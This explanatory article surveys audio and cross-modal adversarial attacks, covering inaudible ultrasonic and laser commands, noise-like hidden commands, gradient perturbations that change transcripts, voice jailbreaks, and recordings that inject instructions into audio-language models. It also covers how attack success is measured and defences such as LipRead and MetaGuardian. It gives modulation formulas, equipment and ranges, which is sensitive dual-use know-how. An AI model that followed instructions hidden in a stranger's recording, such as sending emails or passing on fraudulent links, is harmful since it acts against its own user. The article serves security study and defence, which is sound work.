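# Audio and cross-modal adversarial attacks on speech and multimodal language models

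## What do these attacks target, and who can mount them?

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an input designed to make the system fail in a way that suits the attacker. Audio and cross-modal attacks use sound or pictures, such as commands pitched too high for people to hear, recordings that a machine transcribes as words nobody spoke, music clips and photographs that carry instructions to a language model, and copies of a real person's voice. "Cross-modal" means that the attack goes in as one kind of data and takes effect in another, as when a sound changes what a model writes or which email it sends. The targets are speech recognisers, which turn speech into text; audio-language and vision-language models, which are language models that take in sound or images directly; and speaker verification systems, which check from a person's voice whether they are who they claim to be.

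These attacks predate chatbots built on large language models. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) tested inaudible commands on 16 voice-controlled products, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi. A successful command could trigger one of a fixed set of actions, such as placing a call or opening a web page. Attacks on assistants built on language models can do more, because some of these assistants remember earlier conversations, search the web and send messages. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which information the system has taken in becomes a stored memory, a plan or a request ready to run. A sound that crosses this boundary has not yet affected anything outside the system, but the system's later decisions and actions can now be based on what the attacker supplied.

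Most of what follows uses the example of a user who receives a voice recording from a stranger and asks an assistant to summarise it.

### From the microphone to the model

When the user speaks the request aloud, air pressure bends a thin membrane in the microphone, producing an electrical signal that follows the sound wave. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a low-pass filter then removes frequencies above roughly 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A converter measures what remains, typically 44,100 times a second, which is enough to represent frequencies up to about 22 kHz. Because the filter comes after the microphone and amplifier, it doesn't remove any distortion they create within the audible range. Ultrasonic commands depend on this distortion getting through.

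Most voice assistants also wait for a wake word before they process a request. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, the Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the owner who had trained it. Once awake, these assistants typically took commands in any voice.

If a user uploads an attacker's recording as a file, it bypasses the microphone, and its sample values reach the software almost unchanged. If the user plays it aloud near the device, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change it.

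Ten seconds of sound at that sampling rate is 441,000 numbers, far too many and too raw for a language model. So the software cuts the sound into short slices and computes acoustic features for each one. The simplest features measure how much energy the slice has in each frequency band. Newer systems pass such features through a trained network, called an encoder, which produces a more compact description of the slice.

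Speech can reach a language model by two routes. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model reads it, and a speech synthesiser may speak the answer. An audio-language model works on the encoded sound without a transcript. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give three reasons for dropping the transcript: it loses tone of voice (sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a sentence), recognition errors accumulate across stages, and running several systems in a row takes time.

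When a system transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, a filter or a person can check the transcript first, and anything an attacker hides in the recording can affect the model only if it is transcribed as words. An audio-language model processes the audio directly, so reverberation or a noise that no listener would call speech can also change its answer.

### How sound and pictures enter a language model

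A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. It then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. For each prediction, it uses attention, a set of computed weights that determine how much each earlier item in the sequence counts.

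To add sound, a developer has to turn it into something that can sit in the same sequence. In simplified form, the scheme that Arora and colleagues set out is:

next token = Seq( Adp(Enc(sound)), Emb(text) )

Enc is the encoder. Adp is an adapter, usually a small trained network, that converts the encoder's output into lists of numbers of the same length as the text embeddings. Emb looks up the embeddings for the text, and Seq is the language model. Seq receives the converted sound and the embedded text as one sequence, so the user's "summarise this" and the stranger's recording arrive in the same form. Developers can mark which part is the request and train the model to give it priority, but that priority is a learned tendency that an attacker can work against.

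*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current audio-language models by how they combine audio and text.

Some systems use discrete tokens. The system compares the encoder's output for each slice of audio with a codebook, a learned list of reference sounds, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry, which becomes a token like any other. SpeechGPT, a research model, has about 1,000 audio tokens, and GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,300. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) explains that such tokens fit directly into a language model's vocabulary and are compact, but lose precision.

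Other models, such as Qwen2-Audio, use continuous features. They preserve accent, emotion and background sound by passing the encoder's output unchanged to the adapter. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that this detail also gives audio more ways to affect the meaning the model extracts.

A few models take in sound as both discrete tokens and continuous features. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes one that takes 12.5 tokens per second and adds to their embeddings features of the same sound from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

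The choice matters to an attacker because it affects whether gradients can be calculated all the way back to the sound wave. A gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a tiny change to each number in the input would move the output. Developers use gradients to train a model's parameters, but an attacker can use them to adjust thousands of samples in a recording at once, pushing the model towards a chosen output. Continuous features allow this calculation. A codebook interrupts it, because a small change in the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same until, at some threshold, the entry switches abruptly. Attackers can work around this interruption. Chen and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch with a smooth approximation and attacked models of all three designs with a method they call AudioHijack.

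Models process images much as they process sound. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each, and an adapter maps those lists into the space of the text embeddings. Some models match the patches against a codebook and treat them as discrete tokens. An image system can also work like the cascade, with one program extracting the printed words from a picture and passing them to a text model. Some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, accept text, sound and images together, so an attacker may be able to target the same system through either sound or images.

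### Four things an attacker may want

Some attacks aim to produce **a wrong transcription**. The attacker takes an ordinary recording of speech or music, the host recording, and adds a perturbation, a change that is usually too slight for a listener to notice. In the resulting adversarial example, a person hears the host recording but a speech recogniser writes something else. In the running example, the assistant summarises a conversation that never took place. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) studies attacks of this kind. All its experiments ran offline, on public speech collections and public models, and none attacked a deployed product. Its main concern is for people who depend on audio rather than text, who have fewer ways to check what the machine wrote.

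In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user can do this without a third party, by recording a request for something dangerous and trying it in different voices or as part of a story.

**Hijacked behaviour.** In a prompt injection, instructions placed in the material that a model processes override those of the user or the developer. The stranger's recording might make the assistant refuse to summarise, recite a false claim, pass on a link to a fraudulent site or send an email. Safety training may be no help here, because nothing in the reply need be forbidden. Sending an email is a perfectly proper thing for an assistant to do; the trouble is that the user did not ask for it. (Chen and colleagues use the term more widely. They class a jailbreak as "direct" prompt injection and the stranger's attack as "indirect".)

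**Some attacks fake a speaker's identity.** An attacker might use a recording that convincingly copies the voice of the user's sister to fool the user or a bank's speaker verification system. Besides voice cloning, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) covers adversarial examples against speaker verification, tampering with its training data, and attacks on detectors of fake voices.

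### Who controls what

The same assistant faces attackers in very different positions.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The recording, the request and the number of tries; sees every answer | The developer's hidden instructions and filters |
| The stranger who sends the recording | The contents of the recording | What the user asks, and usually any sight of the answer |
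| Someone near the device with a loudspeaker | Sounds in the room | The device, its settings and the other noise around it |
| An impersonator | A voice and a story | Whatever other checks the bank or the family makes |

The stranger has a much harder task. The recording must work whether the user types "summarise this", asks who is speaking or wants a translation, and it must not sound odd, since the victim may well listen to it. A user who is jailbreaking a model has neither problem. But the stranger can attack people who have done nothing wrong, and can send one file to many of them. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* that a system can perceive an instruction correctly without having established who gave it, whom the speaker was addressing, or whether that speaker has any authority over the device. Both the stranger and the person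 with the loudspeaker exploit this weakness.

Access to the model is separate from access to the conversation. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Anyone can get white-box access to some model by downloading an open one, so the important question is whether an attack built on one model also works against another, which is called transfer.

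Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, found in their experiments that attacks on speech recognisers and speaker identification systems "almost universally fail to transfer" between models. This suggested that a company could gain some protection by keeping its parameters secret. That protection is weaker when the company also publishes a model closely related to its product. Chen and colleagues used open models from Microsoft and the French developer Mistral to make attack recordings, and many of these also worked on the commercial versions.

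### What a success rate counts

Nearly every experiment in this field produces a success rate, but the name is misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate normally counts *goals* rather than attempts. If an experimenter tries 100 forbidden requests 20 times each, and 40 of the requests get an answer at least once, the rate is 40 per cent, even though as few as 40 of the 2,000 attempts may have worked.

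An attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on the number of tries. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when *p* is 1 per cent, 90 attempts give about a 60 per cent chance. With 392 attempts, the chance is 98 per cent. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier study of Llama 2, a text model from 2023, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The study had reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak and 31 per cent for a rival, but its own method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had one.

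In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to ten open models in synthetic speech. The requests succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time when read out plainly. When the attacker could try 20 spoken versions of each, varying accent, emotion, age and speed, the rate rose to 45.8 per cent. Some of that increase comes from the voices and some from having 20 chances, but the two percentages don't show how much comes from each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a control in which the experimenter repeats the plain request equally often. In their test on a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 plain repetitions reached a success rate of 83 per cent. Another study, using a different judge, had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks.

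An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks on three text models with several judges. One attack translated requests into languages for which models have little training data. A judge that only searched for phrases of refusal counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0 per cent). The count fell to four (2.7 per cent) when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

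Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their worked example two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, yet the reported rates come out at 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two.

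It is easier to check whether an attack caused a wrong transcription than whether it hijacked the model's behaviour, because the target words either appear in the transcript or do not. For hijacked behaviour, Chen and colleagues count how often the exact target text appears in the output and, separately, how often the misbehaviour took place. They use three language models to judge most cases of misbehaviour. For tool misuse, they check that the tool call ran with the right name and contents.

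The delivery method and choice of model limit what we can conclude from these results. Feng and colleagues fed files to open models, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of real-world success, where microphones, rooms and commercial safety filters can interfere. Chen and colleagues did reach commercial agents through developer APIs, but for each misbehaviour they sent 50 recordings that had already worked on a local model. Their commercial rates measure how often those recordings also work on commercial agents, which is bound to be higher than the success rate for untested recordings.

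## How can a microphone pick up a command that people cannot hear?

Someone with the right loudspeaker can give a voice assistant a command that nobody in the room hears. The loudspeaker plays the command as ultrasound, and the assistant's microphone and amplifier convert it back into an ordinary voice signal. The speech recogniser correctly transcribes the words in that signal, so the fault is in the microphone and amplifier.

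### What squaring does to an ultrasonic tone

In an ideal microphone, the electrical signal is proportional to the air pressure on the membrane. Real microphones and amplifiers depart from this a little, and loud ultrasound makes the departure large enough to matter. In the DolphinAttack study, Zhang and colleagues approximate it by adding a squared term:

output = A·s(t) + B·s(t)²

Here s(t) is the incoming sound, A is the normal gain, and B is a small number that varies between microphones. The output also contains higher powers of s(t), but these are usually even weaker.

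Suppose the attacker wants the device to record a voice signal m(t). They take a steady tone that is too high for people to hear, called the carrier wave, and vary its strength in step with m(t). This is amplitude modulation, the method that AM radio uses. If f is the frequency of the carrier, the transmitted sound is

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Because cos²x = ½(1 + cos 2x), squaring this gives

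s(t)² = ½ · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²) · (1 + cos(4πft))

When we multiply out the brackets, one of the terms is m(t) by itself, at its original pitch. The terms multiplied by the last cosine end up around twice the carrier frequency.

Take a 400 Hz tone as the "voice" and a carrier of 25 kHz. The microphone's output then contains these frequencies:

| Frequency | Source | Strength | After the low-pass filter |
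|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Hz (a constant offset) | squared term | 0.75B | carries no sound |
| 400 Hz | squared term | B | kept |
| 800 Hz | squared term | 0.25B | kept |
| 24,600 and 25,400 Hz | normal gain | 0.5A each | removed |
| 25,000 Hz | normal gain | A | removed |
| 49,200 and 50,800 Hz | squared term | 0.125B each | removed |
| 49,600 and 50,400 Hz | squared term | 0.5B each | removed |
| 50,000 Hz | squared term | 0.75B | removed |

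The filter removes all the ultrasound the attacker sent and keeps the 400 Hz tone, along with an 800 Hz tone a quarter as strong. The lowest frequency in the air was 24,600 Hz, well above the range of human hearing.

The attacker has to send the plain carrier along with the modulated voice, because the microphone recovers the voice by multiplying the carrier by the frequencies beside it. Without the carrier, the sound would be m(t)·cos(2πft), and squaring it would produce m(t)² but no m(t), so the 400 Hz tone would come out at 800 Hz. Squaring also makes the attack fade quickly, because halving the ultrasound's amplitude at the microphone reduces the recovered voice to a quarter of its strength.

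Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on two bare microphones, one of the chip type used in phones and one taken from a headphone. When they sent a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier, the output of both microphones contained the 2 kHz tone. A spoken "Hey" sent by ultrasound scored 7.6 on a standard measure of how far a recording departs from the original, compared with 3.1 when it was played aloud. Speech recognisers can generally handle scores below 8, so the recovered speech was narrowly usable.

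Some devices distort the signal more than this simple model predicts. When Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet, the recording also contained tones at 800 Hz and 1,200 Hz. The squared term explains the 800 Hz tone but cannot produce the 1,200 Hz tone, which must have come from other distortion. At the lowest carrier frequencies, these extra tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, and the speech recogniser could no longer make out commands.

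### Range, and why more power makes the attack audible

Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana, with laboratory equipment. They counted a command as successful only if every word of the transcript was right. An iPad started a FaceTime call, a Windows laptop switched to airplane mode, an Amazon Echo accepted the command "open the back door", and an Audi accepted a navigation command. The greatest distance at which a command worked was 175 cm, for an iPhone 4s, and the Echo responded from 165 cm. Most of the other devices needed the loudspeaker much closer, for example 18 cm for an iPhone 7 Plus, 10 cm for the car and 4 cm for an iPhone 6s.

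*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reports attacks from a greater distance. An Android phone 3 metres away carried out "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" 50 times out of 50, and an Echo 2 metres away added milk to a shopping list 40 times out of 50. With more power, the maximum range grew to 3.5 metres for the phone and 2.4 metres for the Echo. Song and Mittal suggest that the Echo was harder to reach because plastic covers its microphone.

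Both studies tested the Nexus 5X, a Google phone. Song and Mittal got it to open its camera from 2 metres away, while Zhang and colleagues could get a command recognised from no further than 6 cm. The two studies used different equipment and different tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked the phone to dial a ten-digit number and required every digit to be correct. The range therefore depends on the loudspeaker and the command as well as the phone.

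Song and Mittal's measurements also show that range grows more slowly than power. When they raised the power from 9.2 to 23.7 watts, a factor of about 2.6, the range against the phone grew by a factor of 1.6, roughly the square root of 2.6. At that rate, doubling the range takes four times the power.

An attacker can't keep raising the power, because loudspeakers distort sound in the same way that microphones do. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Inaudible Voice Commands* that at high power the loudspeaker's own amplifier and diaphragm produce an audible copy of m(t), so people nearby hear the command. Earlier attacks used low power to stay inaudible, which limited them to short range.

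Roy and colleagues avoided this by playing the carrier and the modulated voice from separate loudspeakers. The term m(t) appears only when both signals pass through the same distorting component, which here was the victim's microphone. The loudspeaker playing the voice still leaked m(t)², which sounds garbled but can reveal the attack. To hide this leakage, they split the voice into narrow frequency bands, gave each band its own loudspeaker, and chose the bands so that the combined leakage stayed below the threshold of human hearing at every frequency. With 61 small loudspeakers, they controlled an Echo, an iPhone and Samsung devices from 25 feet (about 7.6 metres), a range limited by the power of their amplifier.

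A later, larger version of DolphinAttack had a range of 19.8 metres against an iPhone X and 10 metres against an iPhone SE, according to *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025). This version needed 40 loudspeakers, a signal generator and an external power supply, which would be hard to set up in a public place without attracting attention.

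Ning and colleagues tried to get a similar range from a device that fits in a travel bag. They placed 12 loudspeakers behind a 3D-printed acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose internal channels cancel sound at some frequencies and let other frequencies through. The metamaterial suppresses the audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound into a beam. Across 12 target devices, the attack had an average success rate of 76 per cent at 8.85 metres, with 30 tries per device in each round. On the iPhone 14 Pro, the newest phone in the experiment, the success rate was 90 per cent at 9.2 metres. The same loudspeakers without the metamaterial had an average range of 2.72 metres.

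The apparatus sends each command five times. If the tries were independent, a command with a 76 per cent chance of success on each try would have a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ning and colleagues ran the complete attack 50 times, from muting the phone to restoring its settings, and it succeeded 47 times.

In a very quiet room, a few of the 42 volunteers (aged 8 to 30) heard faint sounds from the beam when they stood within half a metre of the device. Ning and colleagues think this happens because air slightly distorts strong ultrasound. At the distances from which an attacker would normally use the device, background noise would probably cover the sounds.

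### Tables, ordinary loudspeakers and lasers

Ultrasound can also travel through solid objects. SurfingAttack, which Qiben Yan and colleagues published in 2020, sends ultrasound through a surface such as a table top to a device resting on it. Xia, Chen and Xu, in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, classify it as an attack that needs no line of sight, though it needs a special transducer to produce the vibrations. Assistants usually answer aloud, and a reply such as "your door is open" would reveal the attack. Xia, Chen and Xu credit SurfingAttack's inventors with the idea of first sending an inaudible command to turn down the volume.

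NUIT needs no special equipment because it uses the victim's own loudspeaker. The attacker hides the signal in a video, a website or an app, and the victim plays it. Ordinary loudspeakers produce nothing above about 22 kHz, and Xia and colleagues treat sound above 16 kHz as inaudible, so the signal has to fit in a band about 6 kHz wide. Normal amplitude modulation needs twice that, because it places one copy of the voice above the carrier and a mirror image below it. But the microphone can recover the voice by multiplying the carrier by just one of these copies, so NUIT sends only one.

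In one version of the attack, a computer or television plays the signal and a separate device picks it up. Xia and colleagues list a maximum distance of 4.6 metres. The other version uses the loudspeaker and microphone of the same phone. Assistants mute their loudspeaker or turn it down when they detect the wake word, so the command has to fit into the brief interval before that happens. Turning down the volume to hide the assistant's replies is also less useful in this version, since it may silence the attack too. Among the assistants tested, only Siri has a volume setting for its replies that is separate from the one for music and video, so an attacker can silence the replies and still play the attack.

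Many adults would not notice NUIT, but children might hear it, so the attack is less likely to go unnoticed in a home with children. Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them, but NUIT's band starts even lower.

*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a laser instead of ultrasound. The attacker varies the beam's brightness to follow a voice signal and aims the beam at the small hole above a device's microphone. The microphone responds to the changing light as if it were sound. This attack does not depend on the squared term, because the electrical signal follows the brightness directly. In both attacks, the microphone produces a voice signal when there is no audible voice, and the device cannot tell this signal from one produced by audible speech.

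Light travels much further than ultrasound. Sugawara and colleagues controlled devices from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely use, including between buildings and through closed windows. A beam as weak as a legal laser pointer's was enough for many smart speakers, while phones and tablets needed about 12 times the power. The attacker must be able to see the microphone and keep the beam on it. They can often see from a smart speaker's lights whether it has accepted the command.

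### What gets in the way

Ultrasound in air doesn't pass well through solid barriers. Roy and colleagues' attack worked from outside a house when the windows were open but failed when the doors and windows were closed. Seven years later, Ning and colleagues still list walls, windows and curtains as unsolved problems. This largely rules out using ultrasound from a parked car to take over every smart speaker in a street.

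Moving targets are harder to attack, but Ning and colleagues showed that the attack can still work on phones carried by volunteers walking outdoors. When a volunteer walked at 1 metre per second with the phone in their hand, the attack worked more than half the time from up to 6.2 metres. That range fell to 4.1 metres when the volunteer walked briskly with the phone in a pocket.

Noise interferes with long commands more than short ones. When Zhang and colleagues played recorded street noise near an Apple Watch, it recognised "Hey Siri" in 90 per cent of tries, but "turn on airplane mode" in only 30 per cent. In an office, both worked every time. Noise affects the focused beam of 2025 less, reducing its range by roughly a metre at 70 to 75 decibels, about the level of city traffic.

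Wake words offer some protection when the assistant checks who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on an iPhone 4s with one synthetic voice and attacked it with 89 others. All 89 of those voices could dial a number once Siri was awake, but only 35 could wake it. They also built a working "Hey Siri" by joining fragments of other words spoken in the training voice, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need a recording of the owner saying the phrase. Ning and colleagues assume that the attacker can synthesise the owner's voice from a few samples. Xia and colleagues knew of no device that checked the voice again after the wake word.

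A PIN should be a stronger obstacle, particularly for doors and cars, but Sugawara and colleagues found that many systems didn't require one, and that some of those that did let an attacker keep guessing. The researchers used injected commands to open smart locks and garage doors, make purchases, and unlock and start cars linked to a Google account.

It is less clear how much a locked screen helps. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get the owner to unlock the phone, but their results do not separate locked phones from unlocked ones. Ning and colleagues assume an idle phone, perhaps face down on a desk, and none of their listed experiments compares locked and unlocked phones. But ultrasound cannot bypass a passcode, so a phone that requires one before it sends a message will also require one when the request is inaudible.

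How well the attack works depends heavily on the hardware, even among phones that run the same assistant. The iPhone 4s accepted commands on a wide range of carrier frequencies, while the iPhone 5s accepted them on only a few. The iPhone 6 Plus woke to an inaudible "Hey Siri" from 2 cm away but never recognised a command. Zhang and colleagues cited it as an example of a microphone that resists the attack. Xia and colleagues, who also failed to attack it, traced the resistance to a low-gain amplifier, which weakens the squared term. They advise against copying the design because it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice.

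All these researchers attacked commercial products in their own tests, measuring whether a short command got through and, in some cases, whether the device carried it out. An assistant built on a language model can receive hidden speech through the same kind of microphone, so changing the software behind it does not remove the fault. But the success rates for "turn on airplane mode" do not show how such a model would respond to an unexpected command in the middle of a conversation.

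### Blocking the ultrasound or recognising its traces

The ultrasound has to be stopped before it reaches the component that distorts it, so a better low-pass filter in the same place as the present one won't help. Zhang and colleagues propose microphones that do not respond above 20 kHz. For existing microphones, they suggest an extra circuit that detects a modulated ultrasonic signal, computes the voice signal it would produce and subtracts that from the recording. Roy and colleagues note that a second microphone for ultrasound would make detection easy, but this, like the other two proposals, requires new hardware.

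Software has to look for evidence in the recording, and the best clue is the m(t)² term that comes with every recovered command. In the single-tone example, this term appeared at 800 Hz, where normal speech could mask it. But real voices contain many frequencies, and squaring the signal also produces components at the differences between them. Frequencies of 400 and 430 Hz, for instance, leave a trace at 30 Hz. Human speech has almost no energy that low, so a faint signal there that rises and falls with the words is suspicious.

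Roy and colleagues built a detector, LipRead, on this principle and assumed that attackers would know about it. An attacker can add a signal to cancel or mask the trace, but this either damages the command or raises the energy in a band that should be nearly empty, which is itself suspicious. In their tests, LipRead caught 98 per cent of the attacks, and 97 per cent of the recordings it flagged were real attacks. The evidence for LipRead is much stronger than that for Zhang and colleagues' detector, which classified every test recording correctly but was tested on only 14, all of the phrase "Hey Siri".

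LipRead was less reliable in later tests. Ning and colleagues rebuilt it and ran 30 rounds on each of several phones in a quiet laboratory. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on five of them, including the iPhone 12 and 13, but less than 63.3 per cent of the time on the iPhone 14 Pro, the Pixel 2, the Pixel 3 and a Xiaomi phone. Microphones differ in how they record the low-frequency trace, so a threshold that suits one model can fail on another. Xia and colleagues add that a specially designed signal, such as NUIT's single copy of the voice, can evade detectors of this type. Their own detector, which looks for the near-ultrasonic signal itself, made no errors, but they tested it only in simulation because they had no access to the commercial devices' software.

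Detectors that compare the sound at several microphones, or use motion sensors, have more information to work with. Xia and colleagues accept that these detectors can defeat inaudible attacks, including NUIT, on devices with the necessary sensors.

Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, build a shield from the metamaterial that two of them had used for an attack. The small piece of 3D-printed resin fits over the microphone and needs no power or software. Its cavities absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz, while side channels let speech through. They fitted the shield to nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and an Echo Dot, and reproduced DolphinAttack, NUIT and Roy's attack. The shield stopped every attempt at the longest range that earlier work had reported for each attack, and more than 93 per cent at half a metre. The devices still recognised every ordinary spoken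 command in the test.

These percentages count failed attacks out of 30, but the paper gives no success rate for each phone without the shield, so some of the attacks on a resistant phone might have failed anyway. The results also do not establish how vulnerable an unshielded iPhone 16 Pro is. The team left out its own portable attack, which a buyer of the shield might most want to know about. In a test with a light sensor, the resin blocked all the light from a laser pointer. Because the resin is opaque, this is convincing enough evidence that it blocks lasers.

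The shield adds bulk to a phone and may interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as detecting gestures or whether someone is nearby. It also blocks a fixed range of frequencies, and Ning and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who switches between frequencies could get past it.

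## How is a recording altered so that a machine hears different words?

Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone, but an attacker can also target the speech recogniser with a sound that it transcribes as words no person would hear. This works even with an audio file that never passes through a microphone, so a filter or shield on the device gives no protection.

### Commands that sound like noise

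*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes a black-box attack using sounds that anyone in the room could hear but few could understand. It worked because the acoustic features a recogniser computes for each slice of sound leave out detail that people use to follow speech. The researchers computed the features of a synthetic voice command and turned them back into sound, adding some noise. They adjusted the settings by trial and error until they could no longer make out the command themselves but a phone still accepted it.

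The researchers played garbled and plain versions of three voice commands from a loudspeaker about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recogniser. Across several kinds of background noise, the phones accepted 60 per cent of the garbled versions and 85 per cent of the plain ones. Paid online listeners understood 41 per cent of the garbled versions and 81 per cent of the plain ones. These listeners could replay the clips and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who overheard a command once would probably understand less.

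Results varied widely between commands. The phones accepted the garbled "OK Google" 38 times out of 40, and only 22 per cent of listeners' transcripts captured its meaning. They accepted the garbled "Call 911" only 16 times out of 40, while listeners understood it 94 per cent of the time, more often than the plain version. The researchers had judged it unintelligible before they tested it. They suggest that American listeners may have been primed to recognise such a familiar phrase.

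Carlini and colleagues had much more success with white-box access to CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of an older type that matches each slice of sound against statistical models of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. They used gradient descent, which changes the sound in many small steps, each chosen to bring the recogniser's output closer to the target. Trying to reproduce the acoustic features of a spoken command worked no better than the black-box attack, so they targeted the sequence of phonemes instead. They gave each phoneme about four slices, where normal speech might use a dozen. The extra speed barely affected Sphinx's recognition but made the commands much harder for people to understand. Only one of the 377 transcripts that listeners wrote had the right meaning.

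Sphinx recognised the sound in 82 of 100 tries, but all 100 tries used the same command, "okay google, take a picture", from half a metre away in a quiet room. The file took 32 hours to compute because the software kept playing the sound through the real loudspeaker and correcting for what came back, which tailored the file to that loudspeaker. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) set out to remove this dependence on one model and one set of equipment.

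Both versions of the attack are audible. When the researchers put a white-box command between two normally spoken phrases, only 24 per cent of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most people took it for noise. But an owner might well notice a burst of strange noise followed by their phone taking a picture.

### Turning one sentence into another

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) slightly changed an existing recording to attack Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that uses a neural network to turn sound into letters. Given a recording x and a false transcript t, the attacker looks for the quietest perturbation δ that makes DeepSpeech transcribe x + δ as exactly t.

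Gradient descent can't work on that goal directly. A transcript either matches t or doesn't, and most tiny changes to the sound leave it as it was, so the attacker gets no hint about which way to go. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a loss, a number that falls steadily as the target transcript becomes more probable:

minimise |δ|² + c · loss(x + δ, t), while keeping the peak of δ below a limit τ

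The first term penalises a large perturbation, and the second penalises a recording that is still far from producing t. The constant c balances the two. The attack starts with a large τ and lowers it each time it finds a perturbation that works, until it can find no quieter solution. It calculates the gradient from the loss back through the network and the acoustic features to each sample in the recording.

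The loss has to deal with timing. DeepSpeech divides each second into 50 slices and, for every slice, gives a probability to each letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. Nobody has told it which slice belongs to which letter, and a slow speaker may stretch one letter over many slices. Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, handles this by adding up all the ways of fitting the text to the slices. To read a sequence of symbols as text, the software first merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. (The blank is what allows double letters: "hello" needs one between its two l's, or they would merge.)

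Suppose the target is "no" and the recording has only three slices. Let the network give these probabilities, ignoring all other letters:

| | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Slice 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Slice 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five sequences reduce to "no":

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| n, n, o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| n, o, o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
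| blank, n, o | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| n, blank, o | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| n, o, blank | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |

Their sum is 0.519, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that, about 0.66. If the probability of "no" rose to 1, the loss would fall to 0. Training lowers this loss for the correct transcript, while the attacker changes the recording to lower it for a false one.

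Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public speech collection and chose ten false transcripts for each. For all 1,000 pairs, they altered the recording so that the speech recognizer produced exactly the false transcript. Each altered recording took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card, or a few minutes when they computed ten at once.

### How loud is the change?

The perturbations were on average 31 decibels quieter than the recordings. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of each:

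level = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ ÷ peak of x)

A level of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak is 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8 per cent, of the recording's peak. If the loudest sample has the value 20,000, no sample changes by more than about 560. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The −31 dB figure is a mean, and the 95 per cent interval ran from −45 dB (about 0.6 per cent of the peak) to −15 dB (about 18 per cent).

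How much noise the attacker needs depends on the goal:

| Goal of the attack on DeepSpeech | Average level | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as nothing | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
| Make speech transcribe as a chosen phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Make classical music transcribe as a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
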